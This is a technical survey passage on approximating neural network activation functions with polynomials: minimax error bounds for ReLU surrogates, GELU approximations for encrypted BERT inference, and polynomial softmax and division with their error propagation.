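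*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier method that uses Taylor expansions around zero instead. The method works layer by layer and can handle several hidden layers, but the degrees multiply, so three layers with cubic expansions give a polynomial of degree 27. A Taylor expansion matches the activation function's derivatives at one point, so it may be inaccurate elsewhere. For tanh, a common S-shaped activation function, the series diverges once the pre-activation exceeds about 1.57 in magnitude. ReLU has no Taylor expansion around zero because it isn't differentiable there. According to *nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024), the paper on their software, the approximation works only if training keeps the weights within certain limits. The method therefore suits networks trained with it in mind better than existing networks.

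### How much a quadratic explains

Belrose and Rigg trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer on MNIST. They modeled its inputs as a mixture of ten Gaussians, each with the mean and covariance of one digit's images. Samples from such a mixture are hard for people to tell from real digits. At the end of training, the quadratic surrogate explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

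The researchers could not use the closed-form solution for this quadratic. Images with 784 pixels have 307,720 pairwise products, and the covariance matrix of these products has about 95 billion entries, too many to fit in one graphics card's memory. The matrix is simple for independent standard Gaussian inputs, so they started from the solution for those inputs and adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. Higher-degree polynomials would be even less practical.

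The network became less linear during training. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the share of variance that the linear surrogate missed rose sharply, while the share that the quadratic missed hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the network was learning mostly quadratic features during this period.

Language models seem harder to approximate this way. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) studied the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Small, which use GELU, a smoothed ReLU. He subtracted the best linear fit from each layer's output and tried to predict the rest with polynomials of degree 2 to 7. On the 10% of tokens where the layer was least linear, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the remaining variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Fitting separate polynomials to clusters of layer 9's tokens didn't help.

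This test is harder than the one on MNIST because it counts only what the linear fit missed, on the most difficult tokens, and because the polynomials took inputs compressed to 50 dimensions. But it gives no reason to expect that a figure like 95% on digits will also hold for text.

### Why explained variance is not a bound

When a surrogate explains 95% of the variance, its root-mean-square error is still 22% of the outputs' standard deviation, and individual errors can be far larger. The quadratic that explains 96.7% of a single ReLU's variance is off by 0.20 at y = 0, by 1.39 at four standard deviations, and by 15.1 at ten. Under the assumed Gaussian, about one input in 16,000 lies beyond four standard deviations, so these large errors hardly affect the average error.

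A finite error bound requires a limit on the pre-activations, whatever the quadratic's coefficients. A squared term eventually outgrows the ReLU. Without one, the surrogate is a straight line whose slope differs from the ReLU's by at least ½ on one side of zero, so the error still grows without limit.

### The best quadratic on an interval

The weights provide such a limit. If a neuron has incoming weights w and bias b, and inputs have length at most R, its pre-activation always lies between b − ‖w‖R and b + ‖w‖R. Its magnitude is therefore at most

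r = ‖w‖R + |b|.

For example, suppose a neuron reads 784 pixels, has no bias, and has 392 weights of 1/56 and 392 weights of −1/56. Then ‖w‖ = 0.5, and r is 14 over all inputs with norm at most 28. If each pixel must lie between 0 and 1, the largest pre-activation is the sum of the positive weights, so r is 7.

On the interval from −r to r, the quadratic with the smallest worst-case error is

p(y) = y/2 + y²/(2r) + r/16.

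Ali, So and Avestimehr (2020), in *On Polynomial Approximations for Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable ReLU Networks*, give this formula, which they use to design activation functions for private computation. A polynomial that minimizes the largest error on an interval is called a minimax polynomial. To find the error here, write ReLU(y) as y/2 + |y|/2. The linear terms cancel, and completing the square gives

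p(y) − ReLU(y) = (|y| − r/2)²/(2r) − r/16.

The squared term is between 0 and r/8, so the error is always between −r/16 and r/16. It reaches these limits five times:

| y | −r | −r/2 | 0 | r/2 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | +r/16 | −r/16 | +r/16 | −r/16 | +r/16 |

The alternating signs of p's error prove that p is optimal, even among cubics. Suppose a quadratic or cubic q had a worst-case error below r/16. At each of the five points, p's error would be larger in magnitude than q's, so p − q would have the same sign as p's error. It would then change sign four times and have at least four zeros, but a nonzero polynomial of degree at most three has at most three zeros.

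The bound can be too pessimistic for neurons with large biases. If ‖w‖R = 3 and b = −5, then r = 8 and the bound r/16 is 0.5. But the pre-activation is always between −8 and −2, so the neuron is never active, and replacing it with zero causes no error.

#### Why higher degrees help slowly

The ReLU is hard to approximate with polynomials because they are smooth and it has a kink at zero. *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (2016) shows that a polynomial of degree proportional to 1/ε achieves an error of ε on the interval from −1 to 1, and that this degree is essentially the lowest possible. The error therefore falls only in proportion to 1/degree. On the interval from −r to r, it is about 0.14r/n for large even degrees n, so reducing the quadratic's error of r/16 to a tenth takes a degree of about 22. The error falls much faster with degree for activation functions without a kink.

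Ratios of polynomials also approximate a ReLU much better. *Neural networks and rational functions* (2017) uses a classical result to show that, for an error of ε, their degree need only grow with the square of ln(1/ε). But a ratio of polynomials is not a quadratic form, so it has no eigenvectors to inspect.

A higher degree also makes errors outside the interval much larger. In *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption*, Woo, Ryu and Kim (2026) evaluated a minimax polynomial of degree 14 for the interval from −1 to 1. At y = 1.5, it was off by about 4,090. The minimax quadratic for the same interval is off by 0.44 there.

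Woo and colleagues also prove that the minimax error of a ReLU is exactly proportional to r at any degree, so widening the interval to cover rare large inputs raises the error elsewhere. For Gaussian pre-activations and polynomials of degree 15, they got the lowest mean squared error, 0.0006, with an interval of about 3.2 standard deviations on each side and values outside it clipped to the nearest end. An interval of 20 standard deviations, which needs practically no clipping, raised the error to 0.0165.

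#### Least squares against minimax

The table compares three quadratic approximations to one ReLU whose pre-activation is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variance explained is computed under this distribution for all three.

| Quadratic | Variance explained | Worst error from −4 to 4 | Error at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, Gaussian inputs | 96.7% | 1.39 | 15.1 |
| Least squares, inputs spread evenly from −4 to 4 | 90.2% | 0.38 | 7.1 |
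| Minimax from −4 to 4 | 93.3% | 0.25 | 7.8 |

The minimax quadratic explains 3.4 percentage points less variance than the Gaussian fit, but its worst-case error on the interval is less than a fifth as large. Most of the difference in worst-case error comes from the Gaussian weighting, which gives very little weight to the ends of the interval, rather than from squaring the errors. A least-squares fit with uniform weighting has a worst-case error within 50% of the minimum.

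An advantage of least squares is that, with Gaussian inputs, combining the best quadratics for individual neurons gives the best quadratic for the whole layer. Minimax polynomials don't generally combine this way, because the errors of different neurons may partly cancel or may never peak on the same input. Using the minimax quadratic for each neuron still gives a valid bound for the layer, but another quadratic might have a smaller worst-case error.

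### Adding up the errors of a layer

Each neuron's error reaches an output through its output weight uᵢ, so the error in that output is at most

|u₁|r₁/16 + |u₂|r₂/16 + …

with one term per neuron. For 512 neurons with r = 4 and output weights of size 0.05, this comes to 512 · 0.05 · 0.25 = 6.4. If the errors had the same size but independent random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the root-mean-square total would be √512 · 0.05 · 0.25, or about 0.28.

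Claiming 0.28 as a worst-case bound would require a proof that the errors cancel this much on every input in the domain. Random signs are a poor model of the errors because all 512 depend on the same input. If the neurons have no biases, an input of zero makes every pre-activation zero, and each quadratic is too high by 0.25. If all output weights are also +0.05, the total error reaches the worst-case bound of 6.4.

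Now suppose half of the output weights are +0.05 and half are −0.05, so the errors cancel when every pre-activation is zero. Suppose also that the neurons' incoming weight vectors are perpendicular to one another. The squared pre-activations then add up to at most r² = 16 across the layer, so only a few neurons can be far from zero at once. The worst input gives the 256 neurons with negative output weights a pre-activation of 0.25 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total error of 1.5.

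In this layer, the sum of the separate bounds is about four times too large, while 0.28 is not a valid worst-case bound. The proof of the 1.5 bound uses the fact that the neurons' weight vectors are perpendicular, which limits how the pre-activations can vary together. Trained neurons rarely have perpendicular weights, but the spectral norm of W gives a similar limit. Without biases, the squared pre-activations add up to at most ‖W‖²R².

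*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the kind of reasoning behind the smaller figure. When nothing is known about how two quantities are related, treating them as independent gives a reasonable best guess, but discovering a connection can overturn it. For example, this reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, until we notice that one number in each pair is always even. A proof has to rule out every such connection in advance. The 0.28 is such a guess, and the perpendicular layer contains a connection that overturns it.

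Wu, Lecomte and colleagues turn such guesses into algorithms. They estimate a network's average output from its weights by tracking approximate distributions through the layers. For random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage grew for rarer events. A similar method might estimate how often a surrogate makes a large error. However, their main results are for networks with random weights, and an estimated probability doesn't rule out a large error on any particular input.

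*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) builds a verifier from the pessimistic version. For each neuron, the verifier bounds the pre-activation, fits a quadratic, calculates the range of the quadratic's error and adds this range to the layer's output as a separate unknown. It then does the same for the next layer. Because it treats the neurons' errors as unrelated, it must allow for them adding up in the worst way, as in the sum in 6.4.

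### What a transferred attack can show

Belrose and Rigg also tested whether their surrogates describe the network on unusual images. They took the singular value decomposition of the linear surrogate's coefficients, which gives ten directions in the space of 784 pixels, and removed these from every test image, starting with the strongest. The network's accuracy was below 50% after they removed four directions and close to chance after they removed all ten, although people could still recognize the digits. The accuracy of the linear and quadratic surrogates fell along with the network's.

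Ten random directions account for only 1.3% of an image's squared length on average, so removing them would probably have little effect. The directions taken from the linear surrogate are evidently important to the network's output. Belrose and Rigg go further and take the result as evidence that the surrogates capture the network's behavior away from its training data.

However, attacks often transfer between networks that share only their task and data. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. They optimized pixel changes to fool some of the classifiers, and these changes worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes such transfer to different networks learning the same fragile patterns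 in the data.

Different kinds of models can share weaknesses. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) compared a linear classifier, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST. In a given direction from an image, two models' decision boundaries were usually closer to each other than to the image. The paper also showed that shifting images along the difference between two classes' average images can fool both linear and more complex models. Belrose and Rigg's fit uses the average image of each digit, so its strongest directions may partly reflect the dataset. Removing directions taken from a linear classifier trained separately on MNIST would show how much of the effect is specific to this network.

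Attacks don't always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic models. Transfer could therefore have failed, which would have been evidence against the surrogate, so its success is weak evidence for the surrogate.

The test is also a weak measure of the size of the error, because two models can both misclassify an image while their logits differ greatly. Removing directions from an image never increases its norm, so the altered images don't reach the large inputs where a quadratic and a ReLU differ most. A more direct test would search the allowed pixel values for the image on which the network and the surrogate differ most.

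## Polynomials for GELU in encrypted BERT inference

Cryptographers have replaced activation functions with polynomials in networks far larger than digit classifiers, so that a server can run a language model on a user's text without being able to read the text. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work, which often uses BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. The approximation mathematics is the same as for Belrose and Rigg's quadratic. Because these researchers run whole transformers with their polynomials, they have also had to find out which inputs the polynomials will receive.

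### Why encryption leaves only polynomials

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In CKKS, the scheme that most of this work uses, the server can add or multiply two encrypted numbers to get an encryption of their sum or product, up to a small error. CKKS has no such operation for comparisons. To apply a ReLU, the server would need to know whether a number is negative, which the encryption hides. Any finite sequence of additions and multiplications on an input computes a polynomial in that input, so any function in the network that is not a polynomial must be replaced by a polynomial approximation.

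Multiplications are the slow part of evaluating a polynomial on encrypted numbers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* that each operation adds noise to the encrypted number, and too much noise makes decryption fail. The server can reset the noise with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs BERT-base on encrypted text, where bootstrapping takes about 104 of the 141 seconds per input. Each bootstrapping allows 20 multiplications in a row. GELU uses seven of them, and higher-degree polynomials need more.

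### Three ways to approximate GELU

GELU, the activation function in BERT, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1:

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For large positive x the result is almost x, and for large negative x it is almost 0. In between, the curve dips to about −0.17 near x = −0.75. Many programs use the approximation

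GELU(x) ≈ (x/2) · (1 + tanh[√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³)]).

The Taylor series of GELU around zero is

x/2 + (x² − x⁴/6 + x⁶/40 − …)/√(2π),

and the remainder is the sum of the terms left out. If we stop at x²², the polynomial is accurate to 12 decimal places at x = 1, but at x = 5 it is off by about 6,300. The series does converge at x = 5, but only after many more terms.

A Chebyshev expansion spreads the accuracy over a whole interval. It writes the function as c₀ + c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + …, where each Chebyshev polynomial Tₙ swings between −1 and 1 on the interval. If we stop at degree n, the remainder is therefore at most

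|cₙ₊₁| + |cₙ₊₂| + …

at every point. By a classical theorem, the worst-case error at degree 22 is at most four times the smallest possible.

The Remez algorithm finds the minimax polynomial. For degree n, it starts with n + 2 points and solves for the polynomial whose errors at these points have equal size and alternating signs. It then moves the points to where the error peaks, and repeats. At every step, the smallest worst-case error achievable at this degree lies between the equal-sized error and the polynomial's largest error. The algorithm stops when these two values nearly meet.

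Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *SPA*, solved the same minimax problem on a fine grid of points. On the interval from −5 to 5, their polynomial of degree 22 has a maximum error of 0.0000066, while the Taylor polynomial of the same degree is off by thousands. Because GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x, the odd part of GELU is exactly x/2, so they fit only the even powers. They prove that restricting the fit in this way never raises the smallest possible error.

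The largest error measured on a grid may understate the true maximum, which may lie between grid points. To get a proven bound, Li, Wu and Miao multiply the largest distance from any point to its nearest grid point by a limit on the slope of the error, then add the result to the measured maximum. For one polynomial approximating SiLU, a close relative of GELU used in Llama models, the measured maximum is 0.000178 and the proven bound is 0.000196. Their program cannot rigorously evaluate Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function in GELU, so they have only measured errors for GELU.

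### Why wide intervals are expensive

MPCFormer, an early system for private inference, replaces GELU with the quadratic

0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5.

MPCFormer's quadratic gives 10.5 at x = −10, where GELU is almost 0, and 15.5 at x = 10, where GELU is almost 10. The minimax quadratic for the interval from −10 to 10 is x²/20 + x/2 + 0.625, which is never off by more than 0.625 on that interval. MPCFormer can tolerate the larger error because it trains the altered model to imitate the original. However, this retraining changes the weights, so the result is a new network rather than a description of the old one.

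Without retraining, the polynomial has to be accurate over the whole pre-activation range, and the degree this takes grows with the range. GELU bends only within a few units of zero. If we shrink the interval from −R to R down to the interval from −1 to 1, the bend becomes R times sharper, and a polynomial needs a degree roughly proportional to R to follow it. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a general bound of this form, in which a sufficient degree grows linearly with the interval's length. The polynomials of Li, Wu and Miao show the growth for GELU:

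| Target for the maximum error | Degree, −5 to 5 | Degree, −20 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 62 |
| 0.0001 | 22 | 78 |

An interval four times as wide needs a polynomial of about three times the degree. The search raised the degree in steps of 8 or 16, so these degrees are not the lowest possible. Because GELU is smooth, tightening the error target raises the degree much less than widening the interval does.

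#### Squeezing the input first

A domain-extension polynomial maps a wide interval into a narrower one before the main polynomial runs. Woo and colleagues use the cubic

B(x) = x − 4x³/(27t²),

where the main polynomial is accurate from −t to t. For t = 10, the cubic sends 1 to 0.9985, 15 to 10 and 20 to 8.15, so inputs up to 20 land inside the interval. Repeating the step with a larger t each time doubles the interval again. Each repetition takes two multiplications, so five of them widen the interval 32-fold for ten multiplications.

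This works well for the tanh factor in GELU, which is practically 1 at both 8.15 and 20, but applying it to GELU itself would turn GELU(20) = 20 into about 8.15. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose applying it to the tanh factor and multiplying by x afterwards.

Woo and colleagues apply the cubic to GELU directly and judge the result by its average error. For Gaussian pre-activations with a standard deviation of 1, a degree-15 polynomial fitted from −20 to 20 had a root-mean-square error of about 0.125. Fitting it from −6.8 to 6.8 and squeezing the inputs reduced this to 0.012. But the approximation with squeezed inputs cannot output much more than 6.8, so it is off by about 13 at x = 20, an error that barely affects the average.

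#### Cutting GELU into pieces

One can also approximate GELU with 0 on the left, a polynomial in the middle and x on the right. If the pieces meet at −5 and 5, the error outside the middle is at most 0.0000014, however large the input. The worst-case error over all real numbers would then be finite, which no single polynomial can achieve.

The difficulty is choosing which polynomial piece applies to an input. *FESC* (2026) does this for SiLU with two comparisons, using secret sharing, in which several parties hold random-looking parts of each number and compare the numbers jointly. A server that works alone on encrypted numbers has to approximate the comparisons by polynomials as well.

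### The range that BERT needs

NEXUS, an earlier system for encrypted transformers, approximates GELU piecewise, using 0 below −4, a cubic from −4 to −1.95, a degree-6 polynomial from −1.95 to 3, and x above 3. It multiplies each piece by an approximate indicator, which should be 1 on that piece's interval and 0 elsewhere, and adds the results.

Zhang and colleagues raise two objections to NEXUS. It supports inputs from −8 to 8, but in their experiments with BERT-base the inputs to GELU ranged from −20 to 10. The indicators are also never exactly 0, so the degree-6 piece adds some error everywhere outside its own interval. That piece is large at −8 and much larger at −20. If its leading term were 0.002x⁶, for example, the term would be 524 at −8 and 128,000 at −20, so an indicator of 0.0001 instead of 0 would add an error of 0.05 at −8 and 13 at −20. More accurate indicators would reduce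 the error but, according to Zhang and colleagues, would make the calculation drastically slower.

Their own solution is a single polynomial of degree 23, fitted with the Remez algorithm on the interval from −20 to 10. It replaces the tanh factor as a function of x. GELU multiplies this factor by x/2, so an error of 0.01 in it at x = −20 becomes an error of 0.1 in the output. Judging by the degrees in the table above, a polynomial of this degree is probably off by at least a few hundredths somewhere on such a wide interval.

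On three language-understanding tasks, the encrypted BERT model gave a different answer from the original on 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.4% of inputs, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. These figures include the errors from all the other approximations in the model, but they are averages over test data.

#### Maximum and average errors

Li, Wu and Miao compared several methods on the same grid of encrypted inputs across the interval. They used their own settings for MOAI and NEXUS, including domain extension for MOAI on the wider interval.

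| Method | Interval | Maximum error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, degree 22 | −5 to 5 | 0.0000072 | 0.0000046 |
| MOAI | −5 to 5 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000015 |
| NEXUS | −5 to 5 | 0.00069 | 0.00028 |
| SPA, degree 46 | −20 to 20 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 |
| SPA, degree 78 | −20 to 20 | 0.000026 | 0.000016 |
| MOAI | −20 to 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0013 |
| NEXUS | −20 to 20 | 6.49 | 0.32 |

For a minimax polynomial, the average error gives a good estimate of the maximum. The error oscillates between equal peaks, much like a cosine, so the maximum is about √2 times the root mean square. But for NEXUS on the wide interval, the maximum is 20 times the root mean square. Published errors are therefore hard to compare when some are maximums and others are averages. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023), for example, reports average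 absolute errors for its GELU polynomials, even though it fits them with the Remez algorithm, which minimizes the maximum error.

The NEXUS result also supports the objection about leakage. Li, Wu and Miao list an approximation error of only 0.0007 for the stretched version. Almost all of the 6.49 comes from the difference between the encrypted calculation and the same calculation in ordinary arithmetic, which a worst-case bound on the piecewise formula alone would not have covered.

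They also tested the methods without encryption in Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google language model. With NEXUS, the model gave no valid answer to 1,609 of 29,536 multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell by three percentage points. With MOAI and SPA, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Observed ranges

All of these intervals come from running the model on sample text and recording the pre-activations. *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) points out that the stated approximation error no longer applies once new inputs fall outside the interval. The server can't detect this because the values are encrypted.

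Even very rare inputs outside the interval matter because a network evaluates its activation functions so many times. BERT-base has 12 layers with 3,072 GELU neurons each, so a text of 128 tokens requires about 4.7 million evaluations. If one input in a million fell outside the interval, a text of this length would produce almost five such inputs on average. Woo and colleagues therefore choose an interval of 20 standard deviations on each side, which makes the expected number of exceptions in 1.9 billion evaluations at most 0.001. But this calculation assumes that the pre-activations follow a Laplace distribution, which training does not guarantee.

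Evidence is mixed on how well observed ranges hold for new text. Fan and colleagues compared the inputs to Llama-3-8B's nonlinear functions on Wikipedia articles and web pages, using the 99th percentile of input magnitude at each position in the model. The median ratio between the two kinds of text was 1.0, although some positions deviated. They conclude that sample text is a reasonable starting point but no guarantee, and they add safety margins.

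The largest values, which determine a worst-case bound, are less stable. Li, Wu and Miao assigned an interval to each neuron separately. In one Gemma test, 292,421 neurons got the interval from −5 to 5, 45,496 got −20 to 20, and three needed −32 to 32. In Llama-3.2-3B, three neurons also needed a wider interval, but its limit was 40 when calibrated on one set of multiple-choice questions and 80 when calibrated on Wikipedia text.

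### Guaranteed ranges

The weights provide a range that needs no sample. In BERT, layer normalization comes directly before each feedforward layer. BERT-base has 768 dimensions, like GPT-2 Small, so the vectors that enter the layer have length at most 27.7γ + ‖β‖, where γ is the largest gain in magnitude and β is the constant vector that layer normalization adds. If a neuron has incoming weights w and bias b, its pre-activation is therefore at most

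‖w‖ · (27.7γ + ‖β‖) + |b|

in magnitude, for every possible text.

If ‖w‖ = 2, γ = 1.5, ‖β‖ = 3 and b = −0.4, the guaranteed range is −89.5 to 89.5. This is wider than necessary if only one entry has a gain of 1.5 and the others have gains near 0.8. Multiplying each weight by its own gain gives a weight vector of length about 1.6, and w·β + b can be calculated exactly. If w·β + b = −2, the range shrinks to −2 ± 27.7 · 1.6, or about −46.3 to 42.3.

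The table lists the estimated degree needed for a maximum error of about 0.005, scaled up from the degree of 46 for the interval from −20 to 20. The last column is the minimum number of successive multiplications needed to evaluate a polynomial of that degree.

| Range | Interval | Degree | Successive multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in BERT-base | −20 to 10 | about 35 | 6 |
| Guaranteed, separate gains | −46.3 to 42.3 | about 102 | 7 |
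| Guaranteed, largest gain | −89.5 to 89.5 | about 206 | 8 |

A guaranteed range could therefore be practical for encrypted inference in this example, because the number of successive multiplications grows only with the logarithm of the polynomial's degree. The total number of multiplications would rise more. The guarantee also assumes exact layer normalization, which an encrypted model has to approximate.

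A wider input range is a bigger problem for someone who wants a quadratic to inspect its eigenvectors, because the degree can't be raised and the error grows instead. For each neuron, the minimax quadratic is off by up to 1.25 on the interval from −20 to 20, and by up to 2.9 from −46.3 to 46.3.

Much of the guaranteed range probably goes unused. A pre-activation reaches an end of the range only if the normalized vector points exactly along the neuron's weights. For a vector in a random direction, the pre-activation in the example has a standard deviation of 1.6, so the ends of the range are almost 28 standard deviations away. Real activation vectors do not point in random directions, as BERT's value of −20 suggests. Narrowing the range without losing the guarantee would require a proof about which directions the earlier layers can produce.

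## Polynomials for softmax and layer normalization

GELU takes one number at a time, so a single polynomial on one interval can replace it. Softmax and layer normalization, the other two non-polynomial steps of a transformer, combine many numbers and then divide. Division can magnify small errors, and no polynomial can approximate it for divisors all the way down to zero.

If a query has scores s₁, …, sₙ for n keys, softmax gives key j the attention weight

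e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The sum is already a polynomial operation, so only the exponential and the division need approximations.

### The lowest possible degree for an exponential

*Optimal-Degree Polynomial Approximations for Exponentials and Gaussian Kernel Density Estimation* (Aggarwal and Alman, 2022) determined the lowest degree at which a polynomial can approximate eˣ or e⁻ˣ to within an error of d everywhere between 0 and B. This degree depends on how B compares with ℓ = ln(1/d).

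| Length of the interval | Degree for e⁻ˣ | Degree for eˣ |
|---|---|---|
| B much smaller than ℓ | ℓ / ln(ℓ/B) | ℓ / ln(ℓ/B) |
| B a fixed multiple of ℓ | proportional to ℓ | proportional to ℓ, with a larger constant |
| B much larger than ℓ | √(Bℓ) | 1.117B |

The first and last rows give only the leading term. If B is at least a fixed power of 1/d, the degree for e⁻ˣ is still proportional to √(Bℓ), but the theorem does not specify the constant. Aggarwal and Alman proved the upper bound on the degree by truncating a Chebyshev expansion. They proved the lower bound by showing that the first coefficients beyond the cutoff are too large for any polynomial of that degree to come closer.

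For B = 50 and d = 0.0001, ℓ is about 9.2. To leading order, e⁻ˣ needs degree √(50 · 9.2), or about 21, and eˣ needs degree 1.117 · 50, or about 56. Since B is only about five times ℓ, the exact constants for the middle row also apply, and they give degrees 22 and 62.

The growing exponential eˣ is harder to approximate because it reaches e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, while the permitted error stays at 0.0001. Since eˣ = e⁵⁰ · e^(−(50 − x)), approximating it this well is equivalent to approximating e⁻ˣ with an error of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

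The polynomial degree needed to approximate GELU grows in proportion to the length of the interval, but for e⁻ˣ it grows only with the square root of the length. The growth is slower for e⁻ˣ because it bends at one end of its interval, where a polynomial of a given degree can change fastest, while GELU bends in the middle.

### Subtracting the largest score

Softmax depends only on the differences between a query's scores, so we can subtract the largest score from all of them. The results are zero or negative, which means we only need to approximate e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0, and this is easier than approximating eˣ. The largest exponential is then exactly 1, so an error of 0.0001 is small compared with it.

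But the maximum is not a polynomial either. For two numbers,

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2,

which has a kink at a = b, like a ReLU. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *HETAL*, a method for training the last layer of a classifier on encrypted data, compute ac + b(1 − c) instead. Here c is a polynomial in a and b that is close to 1 when a is larger and close to 0 when b is larger. To find the largest of many scores, they repeat this in rounds, as in a knockout tournament.

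The maximum can be approximate, because an error in it shifts all scores equally and cancels in the division, but it has to keep the scores in the interval where the polynomial works. *CGF-Softmax* (2026) lists systems that save computation by approximating the maximum. One of them, EncryptedLLM, subtracts a fixed number chosen from training data. If that number is 5 too high for some query, the query's largest exponential is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, and a polynomial error of 0.0001 is 1.5% of it, compared with 0.01% with the exact maximum. If the number is 5 too low, the polynomial receives inputs outside its interval.

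Cho and colleagues divide the scores by a power of 2 instead of shifting them, apply softmax, and then repeatedly square the weights and rescale them to add up to 1. For example, dividing scores of 0 and −8 by 4 gives 0 and −2, which have softmax weights of 0.881 and 0.119. Squaring and rescaling gives 0.982 and 0.018, and a second round gives 0.9997 and 0.0003, the correct weights for the original scores. Each round needs a division, and squaring roughly doubles any relative error. If the weight of 0.119 is 1% too high compared with the other weight, the final weight of 0.0003 is about 4% too high.

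### How errors pass through the division

Let wⱼ be the exponentials after subtracting the maximum, so that the largest is 1, and let S be their sum. Suppose each approximation ŵⱼ is within d of wⱼ, and let Ŝ be the sum of the approximations. The two sums differ by at most nd. The error in one attention weight is

ŵⱼ/Ŝ − wⱼ/S = (ŵⱼ − wⱼ)/Ŝ + (wⱼ/S) · (S − Ŝ)/Ŝ.

Now add up the magnitudes over all n keys. The first terms contribute at most nd/Ŝ. So do the second terms, because the true weights wⱼ/S add up to 1. Since S is at least 1, Ŝ is at least 1 − nd. If nd is below 1, therefore,

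total attention error ≤ 2nd / (1 − nd).

A general lemma about ratios in Huang and Chen (2026), *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, gives the same limit. This limit also bounds the error in the head's output, because that error is at most V times the total attention error when every key's value vector has length at most V.

With 1,000 keys and d = 0.0001, nd is 0.1 and the bound is 0.22. The actual error can come close to this. Suppose one key has an exponential of 1 and the other 999 have exponentials of practically 0, each of which the polynomial overestimates by 0.0001. Together, those 999 keys then get 9% of the attention instead of almost none, and the total error is 0.18.

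Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires d to be about 0.000005. On an interval of length 50, this raises the leading-order degree only from 21 to 25, because the degree depends on the logarithm of d. With 100,000 keys, the degree would be 29. The error is smaller when attention is spread out, because S is then larger than 1. If all 1,000 keys have equal scores, S is 1,000 and the total error is at most about 2d.

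Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, drop every key whose score is more than about ln(n/ε) below the maximum, because these keys together receive less than a fraction ε of the attention. For 1,000 keys and ε = 0.01, the cutoff is 11.5. Approximating the exponential only up to this cutoff would reduce the polynomial's degree from about 25 to about 13. But a server that works on encrypted scores can't identify which keys to drop, so it would need another polynomial to limit the scores.

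Some running-time lower bounds in this literature, including those by Aggarwal and Alman and by Gupta and colleagues, assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about logic problems. OpenAI's AI refuted SETH in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The degree theorem does not depend on SETH.

### Dividing by multiplying

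The bound assumes an exact division by Ŝ, but encrypted models have to approximate 1/Ŝ too. Goldschmidt's method starts by scaling the sum to lie between 0 and 1. With n keys, one can divide it by n, which is a known constant. If the scaled sum is 1 − e, then

1/(1 − e) = (1 + e)(1 + e²)(1 + e⁴)(1 + e⁸)…

The power of e in each factor is the square of the previous one. Stopping after k factors gives a polynomial whose relative error is e raised to the power 2ᵏ. Newton's method repeatedly replaces an estimate y of 1/S with y(2 − Sy), which also squares the relative error. But its two multiplications per step must happen one after the other, while Goldschmidt's method can do the squaring and the multiplication by the next factor at the same time.

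Convergence is slow when e is close to 1, meaning the sum is small compared with n. This happens when almost all attention goes to one key. With 128 keys and a sum of 1, ten factors leave an error of 0.03%. With 1,000 keys, they leave an error of 36%, and it takes 14 factors to make the error negligible. Zhang and colleagues found in experiments with MOAI that softmax needed at least ten iterations and that the error grew rapidly for sums near zero. A 1% error in the division makes all of a query's attention weights wrong by 1%, which adds about 0.01 to the total attention error.

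*CGF-Softmax* avoids the division and the maximum. It estimates the average of the exponentials from statistics of the scores, such as their mean and variance, then subtracts the logarithm of the estimated sum from each score before exponentiating. This keeps the ratios between attention weights exact. The paper reports accuracy losses below 1% for several image classifiers and a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

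The worst-case error, however, is very large. Suppose one of 1,000 keys has a score of 10 and the others have 0. The sum of the exponentials is about 23,000, but estimating it from only the mean and variance, as if the scores were Gaussian, gives about 1,060. The first key then gets an attention weight of about 21 instead of 0.96. The paper's error bound is probabilistic and assumes that the scores are independent draws from one distribution.

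### Layer normalization as an inverse square root

Layer normalization divides a vector by its standard deviation, so it needs the function 1/√v, where v is the variance of the vector's entries. Suppose the variances lie between a and b, and let κ = b/a be their ratio. Each additional degree multiplies the error of a Chebyshev approximation by about

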